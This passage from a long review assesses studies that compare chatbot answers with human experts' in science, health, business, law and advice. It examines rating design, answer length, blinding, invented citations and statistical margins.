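| OpenScholar, small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | +0.9 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

Coverage seems to have decided most of these comparisons. GPT-4o alone wrote better-organised answers than the experts but covered less, and it lost. The small model's answers were less organised and less relevant than the experts', but they won more often than they lost because they covered more. The team's experiment with shortened answers was too small to show how much length contributed.

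The small model won 51% of its comparisons with experts and lost 37%, a lead of 14 points. The University of Washington's *OpenScholar matches human experts in synthesizing and citing scientific research* reports the 51% without the ties, which can make the result look like a draw. With each question counted once, the margin of error on the 14-point lead is about ±17 points, so the two may have been equally good. The GPT-4o version's 47-point lead is too large to be due to chance.

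Raters also scored the same expert answers very differently depending on which system's answers appeared beside them. They found about 84% of the expert answers useful beside answers from GPT-4o alone, but only about 58% beside answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o, as calculated from the published differences. Some of this gap may exist because different raters judged different pairs. A likelier reason is contrast, since an answer that seems thorough on its own can seem incomplete beside one that discusses more research. OpenScholar's 70% therefore doesn't mean that the scientists' answers were poor.

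Raters spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check the cited papers. Their choices are much better evidence of which answer looked more useful to a scientist in the field than of whether its claims were true.

The published win rates combine computer science, physics and biomedicine. Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the version published in Nature in February 2026 also gives only an overall range, of about 50% to 70%. A breakdown by discipline would be of limited use because, if the questions were divided equally, each discipline would have 36, and a win rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about ±15 points.

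The GPT-4o model in this study dates from May 2024. The later studies of climate science and superconductivity don't update the result, because neither compares a chatbot's answers with answers that scientists wrote unaided. It is still unknown how a 2026 frontier model would do against scientists given an hour per question, though it would be surprising if it did worse than GPT-4o.

### Invented and unsupported citations

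Asai and colleagues also checked whether the papers that language models cited existed. The table shows the share that the models had invented.

| System | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 0% | 0% |

(The preprint's abstract gives a range of 78% to 90% for GPT-4o, which doesn't fit the figure for biomedicine.)

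GPT-4o and the Llama models had no search tool, so they produced titles from memory. Titles in a field resemble each other, which makes it easy for a language model to generate one that sounds right. OpenScholar cites passages it has already retrieved, so it has little opportunity to invent a paper. These rates therefore describe 2024 models without search, and applying them to a current chatbot that looks papers up would be badly misleading.

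A real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. A chatbot might write that a drug shrinks tumours in patients and cite a study of mice. Asai and colleagues automatically measured the share of statements needing a citation that had a supporting one, and the share of citations that supported their statement. They combined the two measures into one score out of 100. The small OpenScholar model scored 47.9 in computer science, 50.8 in biomedicine and 56.8 in neuroscience, while GPT-4o on its own scored 0.2 or less in all three.

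The check covers one sentence at a time and misses support from a citation in the next sentence, so OpenScholar's true level of support is probably higher than these scores. The team also reports that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts', which implies the experts would also score well below 100. Still, a system can cite only real papers and leave many of its claims without proper support.

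### Climate questions: CLINB

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on about 180 questions that people had put to a climate chatbot. Some have agreed answers, while climate scientists still debate others. For the "human" side of the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted an outline and then a full answer, and a person edited both with help from the same model. The paper calls the results hybrid answers. Forty academics, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, edited 92% of them, and 17 members of Climate Fresk, which runs climate workshops for the public, edited the rest.

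The team then compared the highest-ranked hybrid answer to each question with answers from six frontier models, which had no access to search. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed all the systems using rubrics for each question. The academics compared the top five, with three people judging each pair. Six senior scientists, all co-authors of the paper, then rejudged 72 of these pairs.

The results are Elo scores, which express strengths from a Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Scores are comparable only within a column.

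| Answers from | LLM judge | Academics | Senior scientists | Academics, knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 | 1067 |
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 | 975 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 | 1078 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 | 970 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 1015 | 910 | 831 |

All three sets of judges put Claude Opus 4.1 well above the hybrid answers but disagreed about GPT-5, which the academics ranked last. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the academics had become used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts, and that GPT-5's terser, more mathematical writing put them off. GPT-5 also supplied no images, an omission the senior scientists considered less important.

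Where the academics and the LLM judge disagreed, Huebscher and colleagues side with the judge because the senior scientists agreed with it. But the senior scientists had edited the judge's rubrics, so their agreement was likely. The 72 pairs they compared also came from these disagreements, which makes the pairs unrepresentative, and each of the resulting scores has a margin of error of more than 110 points. The senior scientists' preference for Claude over the hybrid answers is large enough to hold despite this, but their preference for GPT-5 is not.

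In the last column, the academics ranked the hybrid answers last for knowledge, by a wide margin, but joint second overall. This is probably because of the images, for which the hybrid answers scored 1486 and the best chatbot only 1042. A person evidently chose much better charts than a model did, and the charts may have made up for thinner content.

The academics edited a weaker model's draft instead of writing from their own knowledge, so the comparison can't establish the paper's conclusion that the leading models match or exceed PhD-level people in knowledge and presentation. Editing helped, since the hybrid answers scored 77 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when rated by the LLM judge. But it may also have held the academics back, if they accepted the draft's structure and left its gaps unfilled.

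Effort probably mattered as much as qualifications. The academics rated answers edited by Climate Fresk members above those from every other source, including the academics themselves. Records from the editing tool show that these volunteers worked much more on every part of an answer and used the AI more. They edited few answers, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that a qualified person's answer may not be the best that person can do.

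### Broken links and missing images

The prompt required the models to give a web address for every piece of evidence, and the researchers checked whether each address led to a real page. Between 10% and 25% of references did not, with o3 at the top of that range. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most references and had the highest share of working ones. When the prompt required an image, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links.

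These rates look far better than GPT-4o's 79% to 95% in the OpenScholar study, and newer models may well invent fewer papers. But the two studies checked citations differently. Asai and colleagues looked for papers by title, while Huebscher and colleagues followed links, so only the latter would count a real paper cited with the wrong address as invented.

A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim. The automatic check couldn't access up to half of the sources, often because of paywalls, so the LLM judge couldn't read them. The judge often gave high scores to claims with no reference if they matched the rubric, and was stricter about missing references when it had no rubric. Grading against a rubric of correct facts can therefore reward accurate claims that readers have no way to verify.

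### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. Since 1986, physicists have known that certain copper compounds, the cuprates, do this at unusually high temperatures, but they still disagree about why. The question is a hard test of explanation because a good answer has to reconcile decades of conflicting experiments.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 specialists, who wrote 67 questions, and assembled 1,726 experimental papers, mostly from the reference lists of 15 review articles. The specialists set out what a good answer should contain, but nobody rated a human answer, so the study has no human baseline or win rate against experts. It shows how far chatbots fell short of what the specialists wanted, which is a higher standard than the answer a specialist would write in an hour.

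The team collected answers from six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini searched the web, while NotebookLM and a system the team had built worked from the 1,726 papers. The specialists graded the answers as good, acceptable or bad on several criteria, without knowing which system had produced them. NotebookLM came first for balance, completeness, evidence and, by a small margin, conciseness.

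Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lead to the selected papers. This is plausible, since the systems that searched the web often cited popular articles and speculative theory. But NotebookLM also had special instructions to write for readers with a physics PhD, summarise the main competing views and prefer experimental results. These instructions closely match the grading criteria, so they may account for part of its lead. A fair test of the papers' value would give every system the same instructions.

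All six systems handled questions with a definite numerical answer, such as the chemical composition at which a particular electronic transition occurs in one well-studied cuprate. They were much worse at assembling an explanation. One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a transition between two phases of matter at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. Several of the papers the systems missed were in the database but never mentioned quantum critical points. The systems were apparently matching words, so they overlooked experiments that a specialist would know were relevant.

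Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that these systems are out of date. Panel members noticed that newer models wrote better answers, but the team's impression in 2025 was that these models still couldn't retrieve and interpret graphs from papers. That may no longer be true.

The citations failed in two ways. Some were irrelevant, such as references to materials that aren't cuprates, and a careful reader could catch these by opening the paper. In other cases, an answer cited early evidence for one theory of how electrons pair up in certain cuprates but ignored later work, also in the database, that had revised it. The cited paper exists and supports the sentence, so such an answer would pass both of the citation checks that Asai and colleagues used, and only a rater who knew the later work would mark it as wrong.

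## Results in health

Clinicians usually rate chatbots' answers to health questions above physicians'. In the newest comparisons, they did so even when the physicians had unlimited time to write. Trials that follow patients afterwards have had more mixed results.

### Reddit questions in 2022

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) started the best-known line of this research with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. A physician had replied to each question in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could not have written any of the replies. The team then put the questions to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

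Five health professionals shared the rating, with three of them judging each pair blind. They chose ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three short sentences that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call poison control. ChatGPT's answer expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, described the symptoms that need urgent care and said blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, which seems more useful to a frightened person.

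Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician thought it had probably reached the intestines. ChatGPT wrote that if the person had no symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had already passed through the digestive system. That is too reassuring if the person had swallowed it only hours earlier, because it could still pierce the bowel. All three raters again preferred ChatGPT's answer. They considered accuracy as part of quality, but nobody checked it separately.

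The main objection is that the human baseline was weak. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a public forum, without medical records and with little reason to be thorough. A quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. The result shows that ChatGPT wrote better replies than these volunteers did in their spare time, which is a much lower standard than a physician's best answer.

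Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result. ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against the longer half of the physicians' replies and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. They conclude that ChatGPT led even against the longest replies, but the replies in that quarter were as short as about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average. The study can't show how ChatGPT would have compared with physicians who wrote 200 words. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were co-authors.

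### What later designs changed

Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten exchanges between patients and their own clinicians from health records and asked ChatGPT to write replies about as long as the clinicians'. This fixes two weaknesses of the Reddit study, but the researchers tested whether people could tell the replies apart and would trust a chatbot, not which reply was better.

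*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* used a large online sample of the public instead of professional raters. They also rated the chatbot's replies to forum questions as better and more empathetic. The researchers then coded the content of the replies. The chatbot's had more praise for seeking help, more information about feelings and more encouragement to follow up, while the physicians' seemed more hurried. Participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies labelled as a physician's, so a bias towards AI can't explain the chatbot's lead.

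The public's preference is weaker in some studies. Lundervold (2025) reports in *DiaGuide-LLM* that GPT-4o's answers about diabetes got higher ratings than health professionals' answers in 46.7% of evaluations and lower ratings in 23.3%. The 95% confidence intervals, 28.8% to 64.5% and 8.2% to 38.5%, are surprisingly wide for 1,810 evaluations. They exactly match the intervals for 14 and 7 out of 30, so the percentages are probably based on 30 averaged comparisons, perhaps ten questions rated on three scales.

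Physicians have also won comparisons with chatbots. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators almost unanimously preferred the physicians' answers to medication questions. But they recognised between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers as AI-generated, so a dislike of AI may have added to the physicians' lead.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Gemini got favourable ratings more than 90% of the time on nine of ten qualities, while the Reddit replies got unfavourable ones at least 45% of the time on nine of ten. Gemini's ratings are useful evidence about Gemini. But the study changed the chatbot and still relied on forum replies, so it does little to answer the original objection, and the gap in ratings is weak evidence about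 physicians in general.

### HealthBench

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which scores answers with rubrics instead of paired choices. It has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician, and the system being tested writes the next reply. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, with 48,562 different criteria. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had described.

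OpenAI also had physicians write answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who wrote without help scored lowest, but those who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians' answers, and physicians could no longer improve on the models' answers.

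The editing result is harder to dismiss than a win over unaided physicians, because someone who starts with a full draft needs little time to keep what is good and correct what is wrong. It still doesn't prove that the drafts had no faults, since physicians may have cut material that the rubric rewarded but they considered unnecessary.

### How rubrics reward completeness

An answer's score is the number of points it earns divided by the total of all the positive points available, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, explain for a newer version of the test. Harmful statements lose points. Suppose that a physician and a chatbot each answer the question about bleach, and that the rubric is as follows:

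| Criterion | Points | Physician | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse the eye with water for at least 15 minutes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take out contact lenses | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Symptoms that need urgent care | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Call poison control | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests vinegar to neutralise the bleach | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Score | | 11/20 = 55% | 13/20 = 65% |

The chatbot scores higher, although its advice about vinegar could injure the eye. If the penalty for this error were 10 points, the physician would score higher, so the result depends on how heavily the rubric's writer penalizes errors compared with omissions.

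In practice, omissions seem to lower HealthBench scores more than broken rules do. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a medical language model, reports that the model it started from lost points mostly by leaving out required content. Physicians who write briefly will lose points the same way. OpenAI notes that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so their low scores partly reflect an unfamiliar task. But an omission can also be a real fault, since a physician who doesn't mention the symptoms that need urgent care may have left out the most important part of the answer.

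### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 525 tasks from clinicians' work, such as choosing a treatment, writing a referral letter or finding evidence. Its human baseline is much stronger than the Reddit study's. OpenAI gave each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had no time limit and could use the internet and medical databases but not AI, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), slides reviewing OpenAI's paper.

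ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of GPT-5.4 with medical search and other tools, scored highest.

| Tasks | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |
| Consultations | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Other companies' models scored closer to the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. OpenAI's models have since improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in July, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects test results. GPT-6 Astra later scored 64.7, according to the OpenAI report described in the section on answer length. LLM Reference warns that Anthropic scores the test differently, so its figures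 aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

The test was weighted toward hard tasks, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean they were wrong more than half the time. About a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make a chatbot fail, and OpenAI included 3.5 times as many difficult tasks as random selection would have. When physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in everyday work, they rated 99.6% of its answers in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate, although it scored only 59.0 on the test.

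ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians were statistically tied on difficult tasks from ordinary work. This is only weak evidence that physicians do relatively better on hard cases, because OpenAI judged difficulty by how badly its own models had answered. Choosing such tasks puts the models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain their overall lead.

Other choices could have helped the models. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, including its own. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells a competing system, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark their system's answers, which scored 62.7 and 65.9 respectively. When they shortened the answers, GPT-5.4's marks went up and Gemini's went down. In 115 of the tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, and giving their system the whole conversation instead of only the last message added five or six points. GPT-5.4 on its own led the physicians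 by 4.4 points, so a choice like this could affect that result. ChatGPT for Clinicians led them by 15 points, which is harder to explain this way.

Mistaken criteria are probably not the cause either. *Position* (2026) compared 985 clinical criteria from the test with medical guidelines, mostly using a language model. It found that the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compared physicians and models, but without a rubric of required points for each question. Physicians again wrote with unlimited time and internet access, this time on representative conversations. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT, above the physicians' on every criterion. The model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. This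 makes it less likely that the physicians lost only because of hard tasks or an automated marker. However, completeness was still one of the criteria, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each answer.

### Diabetes counselling

The most detailed independent comparison is the diabetes study by Guo, Lai and colleagues. They built 12 cases from the records of glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, and invented a patient for each. Six clinicians, all senior UK specialists with at least ten years' experience, answered questions such as "Why does my blood sugar spike after breakfast?" The chatbot was given passages from guidelines and patient leaflets to help it answer. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer on six qualities.

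| Quality | Chatbot | Clinicians | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| Clear next steps | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 |

The chatbot's lead was largest on qualities the researchers had instructed it to show. They had told it to use warm language that builds trust, give specific and practical guidance, and connect its advice to the patient's profile, whereas they had asked the clinicians to write as they normally would to a patient. Clinicians given the chatbot's instructions might have scored higher on empathy, though probably not much higher on accuracy.

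The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. The researchers had suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250 words, but didn't require it, and set no time limit. One clinician averaged 191 words, so the other five averaged only about 49, well below the suggested length even though they had unlimited time.

Guo, Lai and colleagues tested whether length explained the lead by adding word count to their model and letting its effect differ between the chatbot and the clinicians. Without word count, the chatbot's overall lead was 0.782 points. With word count included, each extra word was associated with a rise of 0.00072 points in the chatbot's score and a fall of 0.00055 in the clinicians', and neither effect was significant. They reported these slopes rather than an adjusted lead, but the slopes imply a lead of about 0.68 points if both sides wrote 73 words, 0.78 at 150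 words and 0.86 at 211. Even the steepest slope within the chatbot's 95% confidence interval would leave a lead of about 0.5 points at 73 words.

Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, but the adjustment for length is less reliable than it looks from these figures, because most of the long human answers must have come from one clinician. If that person happened to write less well than the others, any benefit of writing more would not show up in the model. Length had a significant effect only on empathy, where longer answers from clinicians scored lower, and this too may reflect one person's style.

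Raters correctly guessed whether an expert or the chatbot wrote the answer in 697 of 864 ratings, guessed incorrectly in 100, and were unsure in the rest, for a blinding index of 0.69. Bias could explain the chatbot's whole lead only if raters added about 1.1 points to answers they attributed to it, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Some raters may also have been biased against the chatbot.

The chatbot's higher ratings didn't come with fewer safety concerns:

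| Safety rating | Chatbot | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | 389 | 387 |
| Minor concern | 40 | 42 |
| Major concern | 3 | 3 |

Major concerns were so rare that the study couldn't have detected even a large difference. With three in 432 ratings, the true rate on either side could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2%. Raters explained only 23 of their concerns, and 20 of those comments were about the chatbot. Most of the 20 objected that it had misjudged who qualifies for a type of diabetes and weight-loss drug under National Health Service rules, a mistake that a patient could not easily notice.

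### Better answers and better health

A good answer helps only if the patient asks the right question, understands the reply and acts on it. Raters in a side-by-side comparison see a finished question, but real patients may leave out an important symptom. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses research on patients who use chatbots and says that a large part of a clinician's job is working out a diagnosis from incomplete information. He advises patients not to rely on public chatbots for this yet.

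Experts may also misjudge which answers patients find helpful. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 US adults used either a specially designed assistant or an ordinary chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians and patients both rated the assistant higher on average, but the clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with the patients' reports.

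Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, studied chatbots for dialysis patients in South Korea. Fifteen clinical experts first rated written answers from four models and gave GPT-4o the highest scores for accuracy and safety. The researchers then built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one of which used the patient's own medical details, and randomly assigned 45 patients to one of the chatbots or to standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medication and diet than those with the general one. Their needs in these two areas were not significantly lower than those of patients receiving standard care. Only 14 patients remained in each group at the end, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. It also measured information needs rather than health.

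Trials of chatbots for mental health have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which people using a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. That comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot works better than a therapist. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which giving new and expectant mothers access to a chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression over a year.

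The clearest test of physical health outcomes is a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, to work with or without a language model. The model read their notes during each visit and warned them about possible mistakes, and the officers decided whether to act on its advice.

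Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the model found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans in the AI group, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that wasn't significant. The senior author, Bilal Mateen, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in an announcement by NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre.

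Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients without the model, which left little room for improvement. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference was at least ±0.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. A benefit might also take longer than 14 days to appear, for example if a better diagnosis led to earlier treatment of high blood pressure.

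## Results in the social sciences and humanities

Experts still win some comparisons. In EuroExec, a 2026 study of executive decisions, business professionals beat six frontier models by a wider margin than the chatbots beat the contract law professors. Both studies used qualified writers and raters, so the opposite results may be due more to the studies' designs than to their subject matter. Most other comparisons in the social sciences and humanities lack expert writers, expert raters or both.

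### Executive decisions

Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote the 413 questions. Two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and fit with the local market. They also marked it against the question's checklist and ranked it against the other answers. The judging took more than 4,000 hours. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3 across the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist.

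Claude Fable 5 passed on 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 51.3% and the other four models on 18% to 34%. The human answers passed 92.4% of the time, but they covered only 33 questions, and the models did worse on those than on the rest. The table gives the results for those 33.

| | Passed | Average on the scales | Checklist met | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
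| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% |

Fable 5 scored only 0.29 points below the experts on the scales but 40 percentage points below them on the checklist. Its average on the scales was far above the pass mark of 3, so most of its failures were probably due to the checklist, which was written by the same person who wrote the human answer.

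One question asks for a one-page memo to the board of a German grocery chain, recommending one of three ways to grow. The checklist requires, among other things, a breakdown of capital spending over five years and a comparison of labour costs with and without stores in Italy, neither of which the question asks for. A model recommended investing in Germany and running a small trial in Italy, and two experts gave its answer 2 and 1.5 out of 8 on the checklist. An experienced executive might include those figures without being asked, which is the kind of judgement the study was meant to test, but the person who wrote the checklist is much more likely to remember everything on it.

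The same two experts gave the memo 5 and 2 out of 5 for communication. Experts often disagreed this way. Across the study, the correlation between two experts' average scores for the same answer was 0.29 on the scales and 0.52 on the checklist.

### Why the contract law result was the opposite

The experts' answers had an average rank of 1.76 out of seven when ranked alongside answers from six models, so they ranked higher than the model's answer in about 87% of pairings.

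| | EuroExec | Contract law study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A business case of about 200 words | A short question of the kind students ask after class |
| Human writer | The author of the question and its checklist | A colleague of the question's author |
| Writing time | No stated limit | About three minutes |
| Screening | Authors revised questions until a smaller chatbot did badly | No screening with a chatbot |
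| Chatbots | Six, tested in 2026 | Two, tested in 2025 |
| Judging | Scales, a checklist and a ranking of seven answers | A choice between two answers |
| Human win rate | About 87% | About 25% |

The chatbots' age can't explain the difference, because EuroExec tested newer ones. The subject alone probably doesn't explain it either, since one model met 88% of the criteria in the business benchmark by Patel and colleagues.

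Time and authorship are more likely reasons. A professor had three minutes to answer somebody else's question, while a EuroExec expert wrote an "ideal" answer to a question based on a case they knew from work. The screening also favoured the humans, because the authors tested their questions on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller chatbot that probably shares some weaknesses with stronger models.

The checklists may also have influenced the ranking, since the same experts did both. Their rankings and checklist marks put the answers in similar orders, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, where 1 means identical orders.

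Longer tasks may also be harder for chatbots. A 90-word answer about counteroffers has to state one rule correctly, while a plan for entering a new market has to stay within a budget, comply with local regulations and put its steps in order. The models got their lowest marks for reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation.

Salinas and colleagues give three reasons why their results were more favourable to AI than those of earlier studies in law and related fields. They measured experts' preferences instead of accuracy against a rubric, had a human baseline from the same group of teachers, and tested reasoning models. These features don't guarantee a good result for AI, because EuroExec also collected experts' preferences, had a human baseline and tested more recent models, yet the humans did better.

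In a better test, a second group of experts who had never seen the checklists would answer the same questions, with a fixed time for each. Raters who also hadn't seen the checklists would then choose between the answers.

### Advice from Reddit

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot answers with popular human advice from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community about self-discipline with more than two million members. For each of 50 requests for help, they collected the top-voted reply and a reply at the 90th percentile by votes, and generated answers with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the first of two studies, 161 people each rated and ranked the four answers to two requests without knowing the sources.

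Both chatbots ranked clearly above both Reddit replies, and their lead grew when raters considered the long-term benefit to the person asking. GPT-4o got slightly better ratings than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, although their rankings didn't differ significantly. Raters preferred the chatbots' answers even though they labeled them as AI-generated far more often than the human replies.

The paper calls these raters experts but says they may not technically be. They were Prolific participants who said they worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources, counselling or personal training. The human writers weren't a panel of experts either. Their replies were top-voted, which makes them a stronger baseline than typical forum replies, but nobody checked what the writers knew.

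The second study, with 49 raters, tested whether AI could improve the top Reddit replies and GPT-4o's answers for 25 of the requests. An AI revised each text either on its own or using suggestions from the first study's raters. The Reddit replies that AI revised on its own ranked first for overall quality, and those revised using the raters' suggestions ranked last. Because this study included no unedited human advice, the total of 210 participants overstates the evidence comparing chatbots with people.

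In Kumar and colleagues' study, the original Reddit replies averaged 113 words, and the revisions based on raters' suggestions averaged 120. The AI's own revisions averaged 317 words, even though it was instructed to make minimal edits. These lengths cast doubt on the study's conclusion that AI can polish human advice unobtrusively. The winning replies may have done well mainly because they had much more content.

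In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's answers with those of experts in a Swedish newspaper's psychology column, without knowing the sources. They rated GPT-4's advice as comparable or better. They couldn't tell which answers were GPT-4's, but gave higher ratings to those they believed an expert had written. This is better evidence about professional advice than the Reddit study because qualified people wrote the human answers and judged both sets, although a newspaper column is very different from a consultation.

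### The Thai bar examination

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, entered eight language models in a mock version of Thailand's bar examination. Forty-two people preparing for the real exam, whom the paper mostly calls students, answered the same three essay questions on civil and commercial law. They wrote by hand for up to three hours without electronic aids. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet. The blinding was unusually strong because the examiners didn't know that any candidate was a machine and so had no reason to look for signs of AI.

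The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04. With only eight models, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±4 points, so the two groups may have been equally good. The models' scores also varied widely. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best student, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8.

The usual pass mark is 15. According to the paper's text, two models reached it, but its table of scores shows three, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. By the table's count, three of the eight models (38%) and 15 of the 42 students (36%) passed, so the pass rates were about the same.

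The students had yet to qualify, and most of them failed, so matching their average doesn't show that a model can match a practising lawyer. The pass mark is a more useful benchmark because it is what the profession requires of new members. Even so, three questions from one area of law can't show whether a model would pass the full examination, which has four sessions of ten questions each.

All three examiners marked a sample of the answers, and they gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The question was whether a director's actions bound a company. The candidate reached the right conclusion and cited the general rule but left out the exception that decided the case. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but there is no rule for which range applies when a decisive section is missing.

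Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 26 language models mark the same sample. On this answer and two others like it, 22 models gave scores close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked as the strict examiner did. A researcher who used only LLM judges would probably have missed the disagreement between qualified examiners.

### Accuracy where interpretations compete

The examiners agreed that the conclusion was right and that a section was missing, but not on how much the omission mattered. Historians and philosophers often disagree in the same way, so a single accuracy score for an essay can mix factual errors with disagreements about its argument. Suppose that a chatbot answers "Was the First World War avoidable?" and its answer includes these points:

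| What the answer contains | How to assess it |
|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 | Look up the date, which is correct |
| A quotation from the German chancellor | Find the words in a published source and read the surrounding text |
| The historian Christopher Clark blames Germany alone | Read Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*, which spreads responsibility among several powers |
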